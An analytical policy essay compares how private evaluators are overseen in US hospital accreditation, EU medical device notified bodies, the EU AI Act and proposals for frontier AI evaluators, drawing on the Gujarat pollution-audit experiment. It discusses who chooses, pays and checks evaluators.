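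The Commission replied, in American Medical News (2004), that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements and that it had since changed its inspections. The 98% figure is little evidence of how well the Commission inspected them, because an accreditor that passed every hospital on every requirement without visiting would also have been right 98% of the time. GAO complained that CMS's own measure of the Commission's performance could hide problems and that CMS had cut the number of repeat inspections.

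State inspections are an imperfect standard for comparison, because in 1979 GAO judged them less reliable than the Commission's. But if the states still missed faults in 2004, the figures understate how poor the Commission's record was. The Commission admitted that it had to improve on fire safety and promised to send more engineers.

Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Pete Stark introduced a bill to give CMS authority over the Commission. After four years and several failed attempts, the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008 removed the Commission's name from the statute. The Commission then had to apply to CMS as its rivals did. It had 24 months to do so, and hospitals with its accreditation kept their standing in the meantime, according to MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight*. The Commission supported the aim of the change and knew the procedure,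 because it already applied to CMS for permission to accredit laboratories, home care and surgery centres.

CMS approved the Commission's hospital programme on 27 November 2009, well before the deadline. It approved the Commission for three more years in 2022 and for five in 2025. Before 2008 the Commission's status had no fixed term. CMS can now also regulate how the Commission works. A rule of June 2026, described by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), will stop accreditors from warning hospitals shortly before an inspection. Some had done so within an hour of arriving. From June 2027 accreditors also may not sell practice inspections to a hospital they accredit in the year before its renewal. Nine accreditors covering more than 9,000 healthcare providers will have to comply.

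### Why one change was orderly

| | ACICS in 2016 | Joint Commission in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | About 250 colleges | Over 80% of US hospitals |
| Alternatives | Five or six accreditors with room | Other accreditors, or a free state inspection |
| Transition | 18 months, after recognition ended | 24 months, before the old status ended |
| Public inspectors | None for academic quality | State health agencies |

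The Joint Commission had more than ten times as many dependent institutions as ACICS, but its change in federal status went far more smoothly, so the number of dependents does not explain why the ACICS change was harder.

Timing explains much more of the difference. ACICS lost its recognition on the day of the decision, and all of its colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor. The Commission kept its status while it applied for the new one, so its hospitals did not have to do anything. The two governments also wanted different things. King meant to remove ACICS, whereas Stark said that hospitals would keep working with the Commission under the 2004 bill. The 2008 change was orderly largely because nobody was trying to get rid of the Commission. Its case shows how to bring an entrenched evaluator under supervision, but offers much less guidance on how to close one.

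The department's mistakes in 2016 also did damage unrelated to the design of the rules. If it had read ACICS's answers, the court would not have had that reason to send the case back, and the June 2018 deadline would probably have held. Some of the 85 colleges would then have closed, and others would have won approval late. More time might have helped colleges waiting for a decision, but it's hard to see how it would have helped a college where almost every campus missed the minimum standards.

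It isn't clear that state inspectors made the difference between the two cases, although they gave hospitals a public route into Medicare and colleges had no public route to student aid. The inspectors mattered in 2004, because without them nobody could have measured what the Commission missed. But nobody has tested them as a replacement for an accreditor. If CMS had refused the Commission in 2009 and no other accreditor had stepped in, the states would have had to inspect nearly six times as many hospitals as they already did, and they were struggling with the smaller number. CMS had only recently promised to get unaccredited hospitals inspected every three years, as often as accredited ones, and to look for the money to do it.

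## Designated testing bodies in Europe, from medical devices to the AI Act

A company that makes heart valves cannot legally sell them in the European Union without a certificate from a notified body. It can't choose a government inspection instead, as an American hospital can if it doesn't want a private accreditor. The EU has regulated many risky products this way since the 1990s, and its AI Act extends the method to a small group of AI systems. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies instead on evaluators that developers hire and on a public office that can run its own tests.

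### How a notified body gets its status and its clients

A testing company that wants to become a notified body applies to an authority in its own member state. The authority examines its independence, staff and procedures, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which may object. The designation covers only certain kinds of product but holds throughout the EU. For AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lists these kinds by code. A body might hold the code for AI in medical devices but not the one for remote facial recognition.

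Makers of the simplest medical devices, such as ordinary bandages, declare their own products compliant. Makers of riskier devices choose any notified body with the right designation, in any member state, and pay its fees under a private contract. The body reviews the device's technical file, audits the factory and issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The manufacturer can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. National authorities monitor devices on the market and can order them withdrawn, but they normally don't approve devices before sale.

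Because one certificate gives access to every national market, a patient in Germany may depend on a body that only the Italian authorities supervise. Manufacturers can also choose a body in another country. Current rules forbid them to apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment and require them to disclose earlier refusals, but they can still start with the body they expect to be most lenient.

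### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants, which are in the highest risk class. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing group. TÜV had to audit PIP's quality management, examine the design of the implants and monitor them once they were on sale, according to an article in the National Law Review.

PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel described in its file. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In those years it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French health inspectors found the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

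TÜV had checked a file and a set of procedures, and neither could reveal that PIP was using a different filling from the one it described. Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed after the fraud was discovered in France, as Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* recounts. PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV, arguing that it could have caught the fraud by reading PIP's business records, testing its products and making unannounced visits.

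In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union answered questions referred by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. It held that, under the directive then in force, a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court also described the notified body's role as protecting the people who use the devices. But the court left national courts to decide whether those people could claim damages.

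This was a fair reading of the directive, which said only that a notified body "may" make unannounced visits. But a body that never tests devices or reads invoices will seldom find the evidence that would oblige it to act, and it has little reason to look when the manufacturer pays it and can replace it. In TÜV's defence, a quality audit is not a fraud investigation, and PIP deliberately deceived its auditors. That explains why routine visits failed, but not why TÜV kept announcing them for ten years.

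National courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable, so women with the same implants and the same certificate had different rights depending on where they lived. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable to French victims whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, while German courts had rejected every claim. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the Toulon judgment in 2015. France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent. Germany's federal court dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017, though in 2020 it accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body.

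Liability did little to protect patients, since the Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud surfaced. The threat of liability may make notified bodies more careful. Unlike the American rating agencies in 2010, they cannot avoid it by refusing consent.

### Making every notified body apply again

After the scandal, the Commission began sending teams from several countries to re-examine notified bodies, and in 2013 it urged the bodies to make unannounced visits. The 2017 medical device regulation required such visits at least once every five years, with tests of samples, and required every notified body to reapply for designation under stricter standards.

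The number of designated testing bodies for medical devices had already fallen from roughly 80 at the start of the 2010s to under 60. When the EU's Medical Device Regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only 20 bodies had been designated under it. Most old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and their holders needed new ones from this smaller group.

When the Commission asked for more time in January 2023, there were 36 designated bodies. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. They expected to have issued about 7,000 by the deadline, when more than 21,000 old certificates would have expired. One new certificate can replace several old ones, so the shortfall was smaller than these figures suggest, but still very large.

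The queue had other causes besides the loss of notified bodies. The regulation demanded more clinical evidence, required outside assessment for more devices and made each review longer. The bodies also complained that many applications were incomplete. Keeping all the old bodies would have shortened the wait, but some had lost their status because they were not good enough.

The EU relented in March 2023 and extended the deadlines. Manufacturers of the riskiest devices now have until the end of 2027 to get a new certificate, and most others have until the end of 2028. To qualify for the extension, they had to apply by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by that September, and they may not significantly change the device. Some devices will therefore have stayed on the market for more than a decade after the 2017 regulation with certificates issued under the system that the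 PIP scandal discredited.

Otherwise, hospitals would have lost thousands of products, most of them probably safe. National authorities could grant exemptions for particular devices but did not have enough staff to review them all. When ACICS lost its status, other accreditors could take on its colleges, but Europe put all its evaluators through designation at once, so none had spare capacity.

By 2025 there were about 50 designated bodies, but fewer separate companies to choose from, because some groups own more than one. The *Member list* (2026) of Team-NB, the trade association of medical device notified bodies, includes two from the testing group DEKRA, one Dutch and one German.

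### Which AI systems need a notified body

The AI Act's product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. In the first, certain other EU laws require outside assessment of a product, and the AI is either that product or a safety component of it. The second is a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Much of the public worry about AI concerns the second group, but biometric systems are the only ones in it that can need assessment by a notified body.

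| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a product that must go to a notified body, such as many medical devices | The notified body that assesses the product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in a product whose own law lets the maker follow official standards instead | The maker, if it also follows standards covering all the AI Act's requirements | 2 August 2028 |
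| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The developer if it fully follows official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, education, credit and other listed uses | The developer | 2 December 2027 |

When a developer assesses its own system, it documents how the system complies and signs a declaration, and public authorities can check afterwards. In most of these cases, no outside body evaluates the system before sale, so no private evaluation replaces a public one. A public authority does the evaluating in one exceptional case, acting as the notified body when a biometric system for the police or immigration authorities needs outside assessment.

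The dates in the table come from the 2026 amendment. The rules for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026, and those for products from August 2027. The EU postponed them because the official standards and the national authorities were late. The amendment also took machinery out of the act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

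Late standards increase demand for notified bodies, because a developer of facial recognition software can assess itself only if there are standards to follow. Without them, every such developer needs a certificate from a notified body. The supply of these bodies also falls when national authorities are late, since those authorities designate them. The medical device shortage began the same way, when demanding rules took effect before enough evaluators had been designated.

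No official total for late 2026 is available, but probably very few bodies have been designated under the AI Act. Team-NB has warned that designation procedures can start only after the EU and member states adopt further legal acts, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate bodies for medical devices and for those bodies to assess the devices. Team-NB's members have a reason to stress the difficulty because they would rather not go through another designation, but their experience since 2017 supports the warning.

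The amendment is meant to prevent a gap in assessments. Bodies already designated under certain product laws may assess AI in those products if they were tested on some of the AI Act's requirements when they were designated. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end half a year before the product rules begin. A body still waiting for its AI Act designation might then have to stop assessing AI when manufacturers most needed its assessments.

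Another provision should shorten the queue for certificates by reducing demand. If a developer lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. This also gives companies an incentive to get systems onto the market before the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

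When a notified body loses its designation under the act, the certificates it properly issued can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another body immediately takes responsibility for them. National authorities may extend this period. Without an extension, AI developers would have half as long as ACICS's colleges had, and they might have only a handful of bodies to choose from.

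Under the amendment, where the same company builds both a general-purpose model and a system based on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system in most cases. If that system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body. The provider pays the body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can end its task at once for poor work. This should make evaluator shopping harder than under the usual arrangement, since the developer applies to the Commission rather than to a body of its choice. Because the Commission must delegate these assessments, it cannot build up expertise by doing them itself. The arrangement will affect few systems at first, because AI in regulated products mostly falls outside it.

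### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act gives notified bodies no role in assessing general-purpose AI (GPAI) models themselves, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than a set amount of computing power, its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out in detail how to do this. Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, but Meta refused.

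Under the code, qualified independent external evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access they should get, including to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. Most evaluators had far less access at the end of 2025.

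A developer need not use external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, and the developer must justify that comparison to the AI Office. The second is when it cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

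The second exception avoids the medical device problem, because a shortage of evaluators cannot delay a release. But it weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce, as they are now. Higher standards for evaluators could weaken it further by making it easier for a developer to say that it found nobody qualified.

After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These terms protect evaluators better than a private contract that lets a developer forbid publication altogether, but the developer still chooses the evaluators, under criteria that it publishes.

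An external evaluator's verdict has no automatic legal effect. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using risk levels that it largely defines itself, and reports to the AI Office. The report must explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision. It must include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Officials can therefore check the conclusions against some raw evidence.

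The code doesn't bind the AI Office either. The 2026 amendment confirms that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so a developer that follows the code can still breach the act.

### Whether the AI Office can judge for itself

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian news report drawing on Politico, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

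The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how an evaluation would work. The Commission may ask for a model's weights and source code and for every level of access the developer's own employees have. It may also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. In an emergency, if there appears to be a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. On paper, these powers are stronger than any European authorities have before a medical device is sold, and the Commission doesn't need an external evaluator's report to use them.

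The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it, usually through an open call or from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 specialists who serve two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the choice. The Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it may force evaluators to choose between working for the regulator and working for developers, who will often be able to pay more.

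The obvious weakness in enforcement is staffing. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit enforcing the rules on the most advanced models had 36 people in July 2026. The Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS) puts the whole AI Office at about 145 people and says that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150. Recruitment is slow because the EU pays less than AI companies. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The 2026 amendment promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the budget process.

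The AI Office has used its powers quickly but, so far, cautiously. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked developers about safety, security and their use of independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). It does not appear to have used its power to evaluate a model yet, and four months is too short to expect many results.

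The law therefore leaves the final decision to a public authority, but the authority probably cannot yet reach one without relying on the developers and their evaluators. A staff of 36 could probably examine one or two models closely and question the reports on others, but it could not repeat the evaluations for every major release. The power to evaluate would still be useful if the AI Office used it occasionally and without warning, because no developer could then be sure that its report would go unchecked. TÜV could also have inspected PIP without warning, but it never did.

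Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still partly define what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when testing can stop. Even with more staff and full access, officials would still be judging a company partly by its own criteria. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices that would require developers to disclose them without dictating what they choose. That would make companies easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which choices were unacceptable. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would help with access and expertise but would need more of the people the AI Office cannot recruit.

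In October 2026 the AI Office published a report on a planned system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from developers (the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). The system covers evaluators that developers hire, while the Commission's own experts come under separate rules, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop behind the report. In November the AI Office announced another workshop, for January 2027, on evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods. In its notice, the Commission asks who could grade such evaluators, what they may publish and whether they should rotate.

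Scoring could expose weak or dependent evaluators, which the code alone does not do. It could also become a form of recognition that no legislature designed, as the SEC staff's list of rating agencies did. If the AI Office publishes the scores, developers will want high-scoring evaluators because their reports are less likely to raise questions.

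## The proposal to license private AI regulators, and who should pay them

The EU's AI Office has the legal power to test frontier models but too few staff to do so often. To get around such shortages, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the state license private organisations to regulate AI developers and make the developers buy their services. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate. They first published the idea in 2019, and it has since shaped much of the American debate about IVOs.

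### How a regulatory market would work

The government first sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring software that unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group. Companies and non-profits then apply for licences as private regulators by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government licenses several in each field, and every company in the field must hire one. The contract, backed by government authority, allows the regulator to impose requirements on its client and fine it.

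Clients can compare regulators on price and efficiency and switch between them. The government keeps measuring results, and if one regulator's clients have too many accidents, it can attach conditions to that regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

A private regulator would do more than a notified body. It would write its own requirements, and Hadfield and Clark hope it would also invent new tools. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from every car its clients operate and use machine learning to spot risky driving before it causes a crash.

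The proposal's example for frontier AI is the risk that terrorists could use a model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. Because nobody yet knows how to measure this risk well, the first licensing test would be a general principle. A testing company's work would have to justify "high confidence" that a model does not add to what terrorists could already do, even if they use the best known ways around its safeguards. A group of experts would judge the applicants, review the licensed companies often, and turn the principle into more specific requirements as they learned.

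### The case for it

Hadfield and Clark's best argument concerns what governments do now. Most leave the technical detail of AI rules to standards bodies, whose committees consist mainly of engineers employed by the companies that will adopt the standards. The leading international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, tells a company to set its own objectives on matters such as fairness and to document how it pursues them, so the company decides how fair is fair enough. Hadfield and Clark call this a "democratic deficit", because private engineers settle questions about values. In a regulatory market, public officials would decide those questions by setting the required outcomes, and private firms would compete to find the best way to reach them.

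Their other main reason is that licensing would attract investment. Developers spend billions on making AI more capable, and hardly anyone earns money by making it easier to regulate. If the law required every developer to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator, a company with a better test could sell it to all of them, and investors could back several approaches at once.

A private regulator could also operate in many countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition software. Some check training data, some test the finished system, and one uses panels of ordinary people. Each country would license the ones it trusts. A developer could then satisfy several countries by hiring one regulator, without those countries having to agree on common rules. This avoids a weakness of Europe's notified body system, in which a certificate from a body that one country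 supervises badly is valid in all the others.

Hadfield and Clark also respond to critics who see private regulators as the new credit rating agencies. They argue that the agencies failed partly because nobody in government formally oversaw them and the law shielded them from liability. A government running a regulatory market would have to judge the substance of private regulators' work, which the SEC is not allowed to do with credit ratings, and could revoke a licence on that basis. Hadfield and Clark draw a similar lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened after government inspectors had repeatedly reported that aviation oversight was inadequate.

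The proposal works best where the government can measure the outcomes it cares about. Cars crash often enough for officials to compare crash rates among different regulators' clients. Hadfield and Clark say that private regulators would not compete on quality, because all of them would have to achieve the outcome the government sets. This is plausible for cars, but a regulator that tests carelessly for bioweapons risk could keep a clean record for years because nobody attempts an attack. The expert group would then have to judge the testing methods directly, which takes much the same knowledge as doing the tests.

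The small number of frontier AI developers is another difficulty for the scheme. Officials might save effort by supervising five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but they would save little or nothing if those regulators oversaw only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing some. They also concede that governments would still need their own technical experts and the money to pay them.

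### Private governance and the liability shield

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, has proposed a similar arrangement, which he calls "private governance" and likens to bank supervision. In his version, certification is voluntary, and a developer that earns it would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models. Fathom turned the idea into model legislation for IVOs.

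Hadfield and Clark's central design gives developers no legal protection in return for hiring a regulator. It doesn't need to, because hiring one would be compulsory, whereas a voluntary scheme has to give developers some reason to join. Fathom backed California's SB 813, and an earlier version of that bill might have offered developers such protection. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would instead have protected the evaluators, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), by giving them immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

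The shield matters because lawsuits and certificates reward different behaviour. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds a cheap way to make its model safer that Pell's standard does not mention. If victims can sue, Larkfield has a reason to adopt it. If a certificate from Pell blocks the lawsuits, Larkfield gains nothing by doing more than the certificate requires. A shield could still be worthwhile if courts were bad at deciding which precautions a developer should have taken, or if the fear of lawsuits kept useful models off the market, but it would make safety depend on the quality of the standard.

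### The objection to developer-paid evaluators

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, made this point about the shield as part of a broader criticism of the IVO model. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition will not improve IVOs when developers are the customers, because it rewards the IVOs that require the least of developers.

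Supporters answer that the government would revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. Weil replies that this brings back the problem IVOs were meant to solve. To catch a lenient evaluator, the state would need people who can check the evaluator's technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If it could reliably find such people, it would have much less need for private evaluators.

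This is a serious objection, though checking work usually takes less effort than doing it. A tax authority, for example, can keep accountants fairly honest by auditing a small share of returns. But this argument is stronger for an industry with 1,000 companies than for frontier AI, where checking a fair sample of the evaluators' work would mean re-examining most of the leading developers.

Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products and whose customers are the manufacturers it tests. Weil thinks the example supports the other side. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, because they had to pay when faulty wiring burned buildings down, and UL earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay UL today, but they want rigorous tests because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt.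 Much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, so customers put less pressure on developers to test rigorously.

### Compulsory insurance and its limit

Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would set the premium by examining the developer's models, security and plans, and could hire the same specialists that an IVO would. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims, and one that was too strict would lose the client. The insurer could also make cover conditional on safety fixes and reassess the policy when the developer started a major training run or released a model's weights. Car insurance works partly like this in the United States, where insurers pay for injuries and so fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on things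 such as how well they avoid pedestrians.

The government would set the minimum insurance cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil thinks officials could do both without knowing which models are safe. But to set the minimum, they would need some idea of how much damage a model could do. American regulators also judge insurers' financial strength partly by private credit ratings, so checking solvency would still involve private evaluators.

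Weil acknowledges that the approach is limited because an insurer can lose no more than its policy covers or its capital allows. Suppose Larkfield must buy $10 billion of insurance, and in any year its models have a 1 in 100 chance of causing $2 billion of harm and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

| | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | $20 million | $20 million |
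| Catastrophe | $1 billion | $10 million |

The premium would fully cover the ordinary accident but only 1% of the expected harm from the catastrophe. If Larkfield could halve the risk of catastrophe for $50 million a year, the public would gain $500 million a year but the premium would fall by only about $5 million, giving Larkfield little reason to spend the money.

Weil therefore would not leave extreme risks to the insurers. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and public officials would monitor the risks that premiums do not reflect. Weil also suggests requiring every frontier developer to help pay for the damage from a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. The main reply is that the same precautions reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. Better protection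 against model theft and closer monitoring of AI agents would prevent ordinary losses and might also prevent a catastrophe.

That is probably true of security. It is less clear for biological weapons, because insurers have no record of smaller claims from which to learn what precautions to demand. If officials must watch the catastrophic risks themselves, the state still needs the experts that insurance was supposed to make unnecessary. Brundage and colleagues, including Weil and Ball, likewise expect insurance to work better for the risks of using AI systems than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

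Critics also doubt that insurers can price a risk without past losses to study. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents, and that they charge more when they are unsure. A developer could then lower its premium by making its models easier to evaluate. But insurers can misjudge risks even with their own money at stake, as AIG did with the mortgage securities it had promised to cover before 2008. Weil grants that insurers need enough capital, and that their clients should bear part of each loss.

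### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence on who should pay an evaluator comes from factory pollution audits in India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year, who visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included many of the safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI: auditors had to meet set qualifications and be recertified every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify any auditor that filed false reports.

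These safeguards did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while collecting and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was the 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have audits. They assigned 233 at random to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

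- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

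To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how widely they vary. They then averaged the scores for water and air. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings scored zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, so the researchers could use independent measurements to compare both groups. Auditors under the old rules reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% broke it. The auditors' false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would satisfy the rule without looking suspiciously low.

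| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, compared with the repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges did. Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

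About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at plants under the old rules. This is a large change, because for one common measure of organic pollution in water, a standard deviation at plants that discharged without further treatment was nearly seven times the legal limit. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

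The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the improvement. The pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, including cutting off electricity and water, which it had done to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. The researchers think plants cleaned up because they expected the board to receive, and act on, more accurate reports.

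Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business, even with some repeat checks. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the fixed fee. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the reports had already become more truthful in the first year.

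### What carries over to frontier AI

The experiment is good evidence that an evaluator's honesty depends on the terms it works under. It is also evidence against relying on certification, rotation and the threat of revocation while the client still chooses and pays the evaluator, because Gujarat had all of these. The extra cost was small, at about 21,000 rupees per audit plus the price of repeating one reading in five.

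The experiment would be harder to copy in frontier AI. It had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, which made random assignment easy. With five developers and three qualified evaluators, each developer would soon know every evaluator, and each evaluator would expect to work with the same developers again. A central fund would remove evaluators' incentive to win a developer's next contract, but they could still hope for a job there or fear losing early access to its models for other research.

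Because there are few developers, a public body could have a second team repeat part of every developer's evaluation, instead of one in five. But disagreements between teams would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where the colleges measured the same emissions with the same instruments, so a difference usually meant that someone had reported wrongly. Two teams testing an AI model can honestly get different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do.

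For the same reason, the accuracy bonus would be hard to copy. An evaluator paid for agreeing with a second team might repeat that team's methods rather than look for something new. KBRA and S&P raised a similar worry when American insurance regulators proposed comparing their ratings.

The penalties matter too. Gujarat's plants responded to honest audits because the board could shut them down, and an honest report on a frontier model would reduce the risk only if someone could act on it. Even with the board's powers, about three in ten plants filed no audit in each year, under either set of rules. A gap of that size among frontier developers could leave out the one with the most dangerous model. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries, and two years is not long enough to learn whether plants and their assigned auditors would eventually have reached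 private deals.

### Who would choose, pay and check

The remedies now on offer change different parts of the arrangement.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What public officials must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Developer | Developer | Measure outcomes and revoke licences |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Set the cover, check solvency and watch extreme risks |
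| Pooled fund | Fund administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Approve the budget and oversee the administrator |
| Audit oversight board | Developer, unless other rules change this | Developer, unless other rules change this | Approve the board's standards |
| Public evaluation | Public body | Taxpayers, industry fees or both | Carry out the most critical tests |

The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues proposed in November 2026 comes closest to the Gujarat rules. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance into a fund run by an administrator that neither they nor the evaluators help govern. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they would run. The administrator would reject plans that were technically weak or insecure, then compare prices among the rest, and rotate the work if several bidders qualified. A company could object to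 its evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay the evaluator as it completed stages of the work, whatever its findings.

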